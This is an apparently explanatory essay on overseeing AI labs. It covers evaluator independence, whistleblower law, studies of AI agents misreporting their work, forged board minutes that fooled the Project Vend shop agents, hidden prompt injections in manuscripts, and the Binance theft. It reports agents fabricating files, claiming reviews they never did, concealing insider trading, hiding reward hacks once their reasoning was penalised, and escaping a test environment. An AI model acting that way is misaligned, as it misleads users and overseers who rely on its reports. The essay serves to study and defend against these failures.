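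For the October review, Anthropic had the stronger right to veto publication altogether. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. Even an unused veto can mislead the public, because people can't tell whether an unfavourable review was blocked or never written. A lab that wants people to believe its evaluators would do better to give up the veto and keep only a right to redact, as Anthropic appears to have done for METR's later work.

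These reasons for redaction don't apply to Anthropic's directors, who are already responsible for its secrets. They can ask for the full assessment and question METR without managers in the room.

Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full evidence. That would let people with no stake in Anthropic's success see it, but would also increase the chance of leaks. As a smaller step, a second evaluator could read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agreed with METR.

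### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An evaluator can learn from interviews only what employees are willing to say. On 9 October 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides of the dispute. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that AI systems can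 still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports the same account. The company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not say what they had shared or with whom.

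Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds awkward. To decide between the accounts, someone would have to read the policy, the messages, and OpenAI's agreement with METR about what METR could see, and check how the company had treated similar breaches. The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board is well placed to ask for all of this, and it shouldn't settle for a summary by the managers who made the decision.

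Even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, the dismissals may make its employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators. They know that colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong. The researchers said they feared that the communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

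A lab can reduce this fear by listing the subjects staff may discuss with an evaluator without asking permission. It can also put evaluators under the same confidentiality terms as employees, so that an ordinary conversation with them doesn't count as a leak. Evaluators should hold some interviews without telling managers whom they have chosen, because if only one employee is known to have met them, that person is easy to blame for what they find.

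### What whistleblower law covers

California and the EU both protect some employees who report dangers at AI labs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

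The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for directors accused in a report. Boeing's engineers had no such route to their board in 2018.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They can report inside the company or go directly to a public authority. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in narrower circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

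Neither law lists outside evaluators as people an employee may report to. An employee who tells METR about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, although METR probably understands the danger better and may already be working on site. Both laws also concern serious dangers and legal breaches, while much of what an evaluator needs to know is more ordinary, such as that a team ran a test twice and reported the better result. Whether either law would help the three OpenAI researchers is unclear because nobody has published what they disclosed.

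A lab could voluntarily close some of this gap by having an evaluator run its internal reporting channel, which the EU directive allows an outside party to do. A report to the evaluator would then count as an internal report.

### How independent the evaluator is

Payment from Anthropic is one of the smaller worries about METR. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, whereas financial auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. It did use free tokens (credit for running Anthropic's models), mostly to analyse data, but it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably buy its own.

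METR depends much more on labs for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges criticising redactions could affect whether companies let it in again. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, and METR could not insist on continuing. Anthropic may have dropped it for a mundane reason, such as the staff time it would have taken, but a lab might also prefer that no outsider publish the split.

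METR also relied on Anthropic for nearly all its evidence. If the company's records had been wrong, METR would have been misled and passed the error on, and its reputation would have made the error more convincing. Comparing the data with fifteen interviews offers some protection, but all the interviewees work for Anthropic. Evaluators would be harder to mislead if they could pull a random sample of records from the lab's systems themselves.

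SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. During the autumn assessment, one member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

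Since SE Gyges wrote in September, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, so its ties to the company don't seem to have kept it quiet. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can publish a criticism but can't delay a release. Few people can judge this kind of evidence, and many of them have friends or job prospects at the labs. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave evaluators who are independent but easy to mislead. A lab and its evaluator could instead agree that nobody who works on a review may join the lab for a year afterwards.

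An independent evaluator with full access still needs specific claims to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The claim "Not yet by a factor of 2" was unusually easy to check because it contained a number, which METR could compare with 1.97. No evaluator could have disproved a statement that research had become "somewhat faster". Before inviting an evaluator in, a lab's directors could go through the risk report and ask managers what result would prove each main conclusion wrong.

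## AI agents that misreport their own work

People who give a task to an AI agent usually learn what happened from the agent's own report. The agent may take hundreds of steps, such as opening files and running programs, before it writes a few paragraphs about the result. The steps are normally logged, but few people read the log. Researchers who compared reports with logs have found that agents often claim to have done work they didn't do, or don't mention work they failed to finish.

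*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from 2023, in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had a model manage an imaginary stock portfolio. A manager's email pressed the model to improve results, and an employee gave it inside information about a profitable trade. When the manager later asked for a report, the model sometimes concealed the tip. In one case, its written reasoning included "I can't admit to acting on insider information". The researchers offered this as proof that such behaviour can occur, and drew no conclusion about how often it does.

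The trading model had a reason to misreport its actions because it had broken the law in its scenario. Agents also misreport routine problems, such as a file that won't open.

### What agents do when a download fails

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested agents built on 11 models on 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as asked. The instructions did not encourage lying, and an honest agent only had to report what had gone wrong. The table shows the share of tasks in which agents hid the problem.

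| Obstacle | What counted as hiding it | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | Answering without mentioning the failure | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file opens but lacks the information | Answering without mentioning the gap | 76% | 55–90% |
| The requested file won't open, but a similar one will | Using the other file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
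| The agent has no tool for downloading | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
| The document doesn't exist online | Not reporting that it is missing | About 60% | 0–83% |

In the download tasks, agents could respond to a failed download by fabricating the document. The user asks the agent to find a document online, save it under a given name and then work with it, and briefly describes what it contains. In these cases, when the download fails, the agent writes a document that fits the description and saves it under the requested name. It then takes the answer from this file and reports that everything went well. A user who checks will find a file with the right name and contents that match the answer. The invented documents included medical records and policy reports.

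Agents passed off an invented file as real in 22% of the tasks without a download tool, and in about 45% of those where the document didn't exist. They invented files more often than this, but the researchers counted an agent as honest if its reply or the file gave any hint that the contents were made up. GPT-5, for example, frequently wrote a file but labelled it as synthetic. OpenAI had trained it specifically to deceive less. It never hid a missing document, but it failed to report a missing download tool in 72.5% of tasks.

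The researchers then changed the instructions for three of the models that had misreported most. A direct order not to guess and to report problems promptly had the largest effect, cutting the misreporting rate from 64% to 25% for a DeepSeek model, from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5, and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2. Guo and colleagues call the reductions limited, which seems too harsh, but a lab still couldn't rely on an agent that hides one failure in four.

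Dropping a required answer format, such as multiple choice, lowered the rate by between 22.5 and 40 percentage points. An agent that must pick A, B, C or D has nowhere to write that it couldn't open the file. A lab's forms may have the same defect, so a form for test results should offer "not run" as well as "pass" and "fail". Other changes had less effect. When the researchers removed the work that followed the download, agents reported the failure somewhat more often, but two of the three models also fabricated the file slightly more often.

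### Reviews and summaries of files the agent never opened

Those models are now old, and the researchers had sabotaged the tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 newer models five tasks that they could have finished. The models had to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a set of mathematical proofs, and complete three code reviews. In every task, the files were short enough for the model to take in all at once, and the instructions asked it to report how it had scoped its review.

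A script then searched each log for evidence that at least one line from every file had reached the agent. This standard is very lenient, since one line of a long document was enough, but agents still failed to meet it in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The table shows how four of the models, and all twelve together, described their coverage.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed full coverage |
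|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Grok mostly produced filtered inputs, because its reports didn't mention the files it had skipped. The Claude models rarely did this, but they often produced fabricated reports of a complete review. A reader who has only the report can't easily tell either kind from honest work. In the 988 runs where the agent didn't admit a gap, it had covered every file only 37% of the time.

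Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered everything. These figures show that an agent's statement that it read all the files is weak evidence that it did. Agents may be no worse than people in this respect, since human reviewers also skim and claim to have read everything.

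Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, so its results come only from the planning brief and the proofs. It did not cover every file in any of its 40 attempts, and in 34 of them the reader would not have known that files had been missed. These results bear directly on the AI summaries that many directors now read. A company secretary could test a summary tool as Smyth and colleagues did, by inserting an alarming fact deep in an old board pack and checking whether the summary mentions it.

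Many agents can delegate parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. When the researchers required this, agents covered more of the files, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

### Misreports in real software work

Tests that researchers design may not match ordinary use, so *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations between software developers and their agents. It compared 435 randomly chosen reports from these conversations with the logs, and found at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support in 162 of the reports (37%). Sampling error could shift that figure by four or five percentage points.

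Agents made many false claims after doing real work. In one case, a developer's program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of the instructions it should have run did.

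Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a developer challenged them. About 69% overstated success, for example by saying that something worked without sufficient evidence in the log. Resolving such a problem took 4.3 further messages from the developer on average, and about 13 minutes of the agent's working time. These figures cover only problems that somebody noticed. A developer can restart a server and see the error, but a director who reads a false claim about a safety test has no similarly direct way to check it.

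Agents that do scientific research can also mislead by running an experiment many times and reporting the best result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises a study by Owen, *InnovationEval*, in which agents did this and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed awareness of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection. The reported number is real, but it is a filtered input, like the ten best results a manager picks from 200. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 will be about 1.9 points above the average by luck alone.

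*Beyond fabrication* cites another evaluation, MLR-Bench, which reported fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

### What happens when training punishes admissions

Labs train models partly by trial and error. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A shortcut that fools the grader, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of having the program compute them, also scores well. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they act and often mention the shortcut there, which gives the lab an easy way to notice it.

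Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

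Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew in line with those features. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The problem would have grown by a quarter and become harder to see, but someone who judged the run by counting words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half.

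The penalty had this effect because a model can avoid it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. The grader still rewarded shortcuts that worked, so writing about them less avoided the penalty while keeping the reward. Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible during training, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though two runs can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

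Managers can produce the same result in people. If an engineering manager reprimands everyone who admits to skipping a test, fewer people will admit it, and the manager may conclude that the team is skipping fewer tests. Guo and colleagues took the term "upward deception" from management research on subordinates who hide bad news from their bosses to look good or avoid punishment. Staff do this partly out of fear, but a model doesn't need to feel fear for training to make its admissions rarer.

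A lab can still penalise a shortcut that it discovers in another way, such as with a hidden test, just as a manager can discipline someone after an audit without punishing voluntary admissions. But it can be hard to keep admissions separate from penalties. If every admission leads to an audit and every audit to a reprimand, staff will soon stop admitting things. Similarly, if a lab uses a model's reasoning to decide which shortcuts to penalise, the model may stop revealing shortcuts in its reasoning, though more slowly.

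Google's figures concern the model's reasoning, which users may never read, but the same pressure can act on the final report. If a grader lowers a report's score for admitting "I ran only 160 of the 200 tests", it rewards the model for leaving that sentence out. Graders can also reward false assurances. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to predict what an agent's tools would return and began adding assurances of success to its predictions. The grading model gave these predictions higher scores, although they were no more accurate.

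### Error, reward and intent

An agent that runs 160 tests and reports 200 passes may have made an error, such as misreading a program's output. It may instead have reported complete success because training rewarded such reports, without any plan to mislead. Guo and colleagues suspect this happened in their own experiments. They argue that training favours answers that look finished, and that an agent may treat a message like "file not found" as a minor glitch because nothing bad happens when it ignores the message. Finally, the agent may have intended to deceive, meaning that it had accurate information but wrote something false so that the reader would believe it.

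Error alone doesn't explain the evidence well. Honest mistakes should sometimes make the work look worse than it was, for example when an agent reports that a test failed although it passed, but the misreports in these studies mostly make the agent's work look better. This is only suggestive, since developers are more likely to challenge an overstatement than an understatement. A better test would be to tell the agent in half the runs that somebody will read the log. Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both halves, so a large difference would suggest a cause other than error.

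Some logs also make a simple error unlikely. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, an agent looked for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner. It logged "Dose found: None", then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent had the accurate information, but this doesn't prove that it intended to deceive. A student who guesses in a multiple-choice exam also knows they don't know the answer, and we wouldn't normally call the guess a lie.

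A model most plausibly intends to deceive when its reasoning includes a plan to conceal something, as in the stock-trading experiment. In experiments set in an AI lab, Anthropic found that one model secretly changed the work and let it appear successful, while several others disclosed their changes.

Whether a false report comes from an error, a trained habit or an intent to deceive matters most when a lab decides what to fix. Running the task again may expose an error, but a second run could easily repeat a trained habit, which the lab would have to fix by changing the training. If a model might intend to deceive, the lab also needs logs that the model can't edit, and should expect it to behave better when it appears to be under observation. A director who only wants to know whether the 200 passes are real doesn't need to know the motive, because a log that the agent couldn't alter will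 show how many tests it ran.

### Are the experiments too artificial?

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think much of the research on scheming AI is too weak to support strong conclusions. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and such anecdotes persuaded many researchers. Herb Terrace then documented and statistically analysed his own chimpanzee's exchanges with its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

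Critics argue that AI researchers pick striking examples, leave out control conditions, don't define what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human motives. Many experiments also put the model in a story that practically invites bad behaviour. One example isn't enough to establish a motive. If a tennis player calls a good serve out, we would need a record of many calls to know whether the player was cheating or had misjudged it.

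This seems a fair criticism of how people have used the stock-trading experiment, whose researchers had warned against reading much into a single example. It applies less to the later work. Guo and colleagues counted results across 200 tasks, and broken tools are common in office work, though the researchers broke these on purpose. Smyth and colleagues introduced no obstacles and measured coverage from the logs. The reports that Yang and colleagues sampled came from people doing their own work.

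Some of the criticism still applies. Guo and colleagues call the behaviour deception, but their formal definition requires only that the report makes the work look more successful than the log does. Summerfield and colleagues would reserve the word for a system that privately keeps an accurate picture while giving a false one. Smyth and colleagues avoid this problem by making no claim about intent. However, they used the model Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each report admitted its gaps, and any errors it made could have changed the proportions of admissions, omissions and false claims.

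Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the reply that we should accept weaker evidence of scheming AI because it could be catastrophic. They answer that the size of a danger shouldn't change how we assess the evidence, and that poor research would discredit the whole field. I think they are right about what scientists should conclude, but a board deciding whether to have someone read the logs before a release faces a different choice. Reading them takes little effort compared with the harm of releasing a dangerous model by mistake, so even a modest chance of a false report justifies it.

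### Models in a lab's own evaluations

The labs acknowledge much of this in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues quote several from 2026. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Anthropic also warned that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If such a claim is false, the agent is a deceived intermediary, and so is an employee who trusts its report.

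Labs can't assume that pre-release tests will catch the worst behaviour. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise that a model can't solve within the rules.

AI models are doing more of the work that labs rely on to judge whether a model is safe. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that some parts of the research are becoming automated, with people still involved. Those people can catch more misreporting if they see the logs rather than only the agents' accounts of them.

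Suppose five agents each run one part of an evaluation and write a report on it. If each report independently has a 37% chance of containing a false or unsupported claim, the chance that at least one report contains such a claim is about 90%. Error rates in software work may be a poor guide to those in safety testing, and most such claims are probably minor. But the person who drafts the risk report cannot tell from the five reports which ones are serious.

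Mistakes in a test for dangerous abilities also tend to make the model look safer. If a tool breaks halfway through, the model under test will probably fail the task, and the result will look like evidence that it lacks the ability. An honest agent running the test would report the broken tool, but one that behaves like those in Guo and colleagues' tasks might report only the low score, which nobody at the lab has much reason to question. People should therefore check surprisingly safe results at least as closely as alarming ones.

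Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Its alarms would be right more often than a deepfake detector's, because false claims are much more common than fake callers. If it caught 90% of the reports that contain a false claim and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about 91% of its alarms would be right.

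The checker would still miss some false claims, and if a lab built it on the same model as the agent, both might make the same mistakes. For simple questions, a lab can use an ordinary script instead of a model. Smyth and colleagues used one to work out which files each agent had opened, and a lab could use one to count how many of the planned tests ran and print that number beside the one the agent reported.

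## Forged documents given to AI assistants and agents

An AI agent that reports its own work accurately can still pass on false information if someone gives it a forged document. In late 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists used fake board minutes to take control of a small shop from the two AI agents that ran it.

### The board coup at the Wall Street Journal

The shop was a cabinet, a fridge and a touch screen in the newspaper's office. A modified version of Anthropic's Claude, named Claudius, ordered the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. Anthropic had already tried such a shop in its own office, and wrote after that first phase that it would not hire Claudius because Claudius had made too many mistakes. Anthropic later invited the newspaper's staff to look for weaknesses. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI,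 dates the installation to mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, the columnist who stocked the shelves, described the next three weeks in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

The journalists manipulated the first version of Claudius without forged documents. One of them told it that it was breaking a company rule he had invented, and ordered it to stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the shop had soon lost more than $1,000.

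Anthropic then installed a second version with a newer model and an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, whose job was to keep Claudius in line. For a while Claudius refused discounts and special requests. Then Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, gave it two forgeries. The first was a PDF stating that the shop was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. The second was a set of minutes that named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and ordered a "temporary suspension of all for-profit vending activities".

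Claudius passed this on to Seymour. Seymour responded with confusion, discussed it with Claudius, and then accepted the board's decision. Everything in the shop became free again.

Like Fideuram's chairman, Claudius was a deceived intermediary. Seymour heard about the vote from Claudius, which had no reason to lie, but when the two discussed it, Claudius could only repeat what the forged papers said. Asking a director might not have helped, because the only directors the agents knew of were the people named in the minutes, who were benefiting from the free snacks. The agents needed a list of directors that Anthropic had given them before the dispute, or a rule that only the people running the experiment could change Seymour's powers.

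Anthropic and Andon Labs, the start-up that built the shop's systems, suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. A model may lose track of its original instructions as a conversation gets longer. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it offers to customers. Both explanations may be partly right, but even with plenty of space left in its context window, an agent without a list of directors couldn't have told real minutes from false ones.

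Claudius had also accepted claims about authority that came with no supporting document. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a vote in the company's office on what to call the new chief executive. One employee claimed that an entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence and, after further prompting, announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to step in and give the post to Seymour.

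### What Anthropic changed, and whether it helped

Between the first phase and the second, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, revised instructions and better tools, such as a customer database and a stock list that showed what each item cost. It also added two agents, Seymour and one that made branded clothing. It added no new defences against people trying to trick the agents.

The shops did better business, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius became reliable at finding goods and pricing them sensibly for customers who dealt with it honestly. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both were more realistic.

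Seymour's contribution was much less clear. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and neither brought in any money. Seymour turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved roughly 89% of them. A human manager who approved that many exceptions would be a weak control. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money despite having Seymour as its chief executive.

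These comparisons are over time, and several changes were made together, so they can't show how much each change achieved. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of haggling, which would have reduced the discounts whatever the company did.

Claudius improved far more at ordinary trading than at resisting forgery, and determined tricksters could still fool it. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like a friend than a shopkeeper. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but a board should still be careful about judging an agent's resistance to forgery by how well it does its normal work.

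### Instructions hidden in documents

Anyone who opened the minutes could read Long's forgeries, and Stern thought an AI had obviously written them. An attacker can also hide text in a document so that the human reader never sees it.

When a director asks an AI assistant to summarise a report, the software typically sends the model one long text containing the standing instructions from whoever set up the assistant, the director's request, and the report. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It*, a paper on AI-assisted peer review cited here as *ChatGPT* (2025), mentions research showing that many services simply join these pieces together. A person who reads "ignore the previous page" in a supplier's report knows that the supplier wrote it, but the model has to infer this from the text and sometimes treats a sentence in the report as an instruction from the director. Exploiting this confusion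 to attack an assistant is called prompt injection.

Some academics have used prompt injection to get good reviews. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to assess a paper before publication, and some of those reviewers now paste the paper into an AI model. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 manuscripts, posted online by July 2025, that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The instructions ranged from simple orders to be positive to detailed schemes for evaluating the work. The true number of such manuscripts may be higher, because authors can hide an instruction while reviewers have the paper and remove it before publication.

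The instructions consistently favoured the paper's authors, which weakens one defence of the practice, that they were traps for reviewers who used AI improperly. A harmless instruction, such as one to include an unusual word, would also have exposed those reviewers.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that in controlled studies such instructions raised the ratings that several AI review systems gave and reduced the number of weaknesses they mentioned.

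The same trick could also work in an email to a company's board, since many directors now read AI summaries. Suppose a supplier of monitoring software has to tell an AI lab's board about a serious fault in the software. It sends a long, accurate email, but adds a line of white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to describe the fault as repaired. A director who reads an AI summary of the email then reads that the fault has been repaired.

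A call-back check would not catch this, because the supplier really did send the email. The director might also trust the summary more than the supplier's words, since the summary comes from the director's own assistant. Opening the email would be enough to correct the mistake, because the director would read about the fault even without seeing the white letters.

Software can look for hidden text by comparing the text stored in a file with the words it reads from an image of the page as a person would see it. If words appear only in the stored text, somebody may have hidden them. *ChatGPT* describes a tool of this kind, PhantomLint, and notes that it depends on how well the software reads the image and can be expensive to run on many documents. The tool can't help when a document has no hidden text, as with Long's minutes.

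An author can also influence an AI assistant without giving it any instructions. Studies covered by *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after someone reworded them without changing the science, by an average of 0.45 points in one case. In another, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to papers that AI agents had written without doing any real experiments. A manager could therefore redraft a risk report until an AI summary of it sounded reassuring, while keeping every fact. No detector would find an attack, because each draft would be ordinary writing.

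### The AI tool in the Binance theft

An attacker may also be able to misuse an AI tool's access to a company's systems. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. An internal AI tool played some part in the theft, though commentators disagree about how large a part.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of Binance's own investigation. In June, an engineer on the team that looks after the exchange's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September, they offered a second engineer a job at a nonexistent company and got him to download a test assignment containing malware onto his work computer.

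On 20 October the hackers used his computer and the internal AI tool to get into the machines of two more employees, one of whom was the engineer from June. From one machine they took credentials that let them install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they logged on to the other machine, used those credentials to run a malicious script, and began emptying wallets within minutes.

Some reports describe AI as central to the theft. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, traces it to the first engineer's wish to try an AI coding tool. (Vibe coding means having an AI write software from a description.) Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the hackers used the internal AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets.

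Ori Segal, who runs a security company, takes the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He agrees that the hijacked tool was new, and calls this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI. But he says "none of it required a model" about the rest of the attack, which used a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission.

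Segal is more convincing about the theft as a whole. Vibe coding explains little of it, because the engineer in June could have picked up the same malware while looking for any other program. In Constantin's own timeline, the hackers used the AI tool to reach two developers' systems and used stolen credentials to attack the wallets.

However, the hackers may have needed the AI tool. The second engineer's computer apparently did not give them what they needed, and the tool helped them get from there to the two machines that did. It may only have saved them time, but if they had no other route, Binance might have prevented the theft by limiting what the tool could reach. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it saw a problem there.

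It's also unclear from Muncaster's account whether the hackers deceived the tool with false instructions or just used it as the engineer was allowed to. In the second case, even perfect detection of forged documents would have made no difference, because the request would have come from an employee's real account.

A lab's internal assistant may be able to search code, read safety reports and send messages, so the lab should work out what someone could do with it from one stolen laptop. Segal also suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who run something dangerous while job hunting, because reporting it means admitting that they were looking for a new job.

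### How an agent differs from a deceived colleague

One advantage of an AI agent over a person in a decision process is that its response to forged documents is easier to test. Fideuram could not have tested its chairman a thousand times to see how often he would believe a fake lawyer. A lab can give an agent thousands of forged minutes, emails and test results overnight, change one detail at a time, and count how many it accepts. It can repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

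A lab can also set limits that the agent can't bypass. Anthropic did not let Claudius make payments directly, so the agent had to go to a human before buying anything. A finance director may feel unable to refuse when a chairman asks for an exception. But a forged document can't make an agent send money or publish a model's weights if the agent has no way to do so, although it can still lead the agent to mislead someone who can.

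In a column on the theft, South Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* recommends building the defence around limits on what an assistant can access and do. 이 argues that an assistant that summarises documents doesn't need to see the whole customer database or send files to arbitrary addresses. The column also recommends that companies separate permission to read from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. Telling an assistant to ignore outsiders' instructions isn't enough, because the limits should still hold when someone fools it.

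The main disadvantage of agents is that their mistakes are easy to repeat. An attacker who can use the same model, or one like it, can practise in private until a forgery works, and that forgery may then work on every copy of the model. If ten directors all read the same assistant's summary of a forged report, they may all receive the same mistake, whereas one of them might have noticed something odd in the report itself.

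### Why a second copy is a poor second opinion

A lab might try to solve this by having a second AI check the first one's conclusion. Project Vend partly tested this idea by requiring an AI called Seymour to approve the financial decisions of another AI, Claudius. Anthropic found that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which it said made sense because both ran on the same underlying model.

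In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. American law has banned this kind of contract for onions since 1958, but the agent Claudius was ready to go ahead, and a second agent, Seymour, approved the plan without catching the problem. They cancelled it only after another employee told them about the ban.

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails on the same documents as the first. Suppose an assistant accepts 10% of forged documents. The chance that a forgery gets past both checks is

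0.1 × c

where c is the chance that the second check accepts a forgery that has already fooled the first. If the second check also accepts 10% of forgeries but makes its mistakes independently, c is 0.1, and 1% of forgeries get past both. If it is a copy that accepts nine out of ten of the forgeries that fooled the first, c is 0.9, and 9% get past both. In the second case the lab has paid for two checks and is barely safer than with one.

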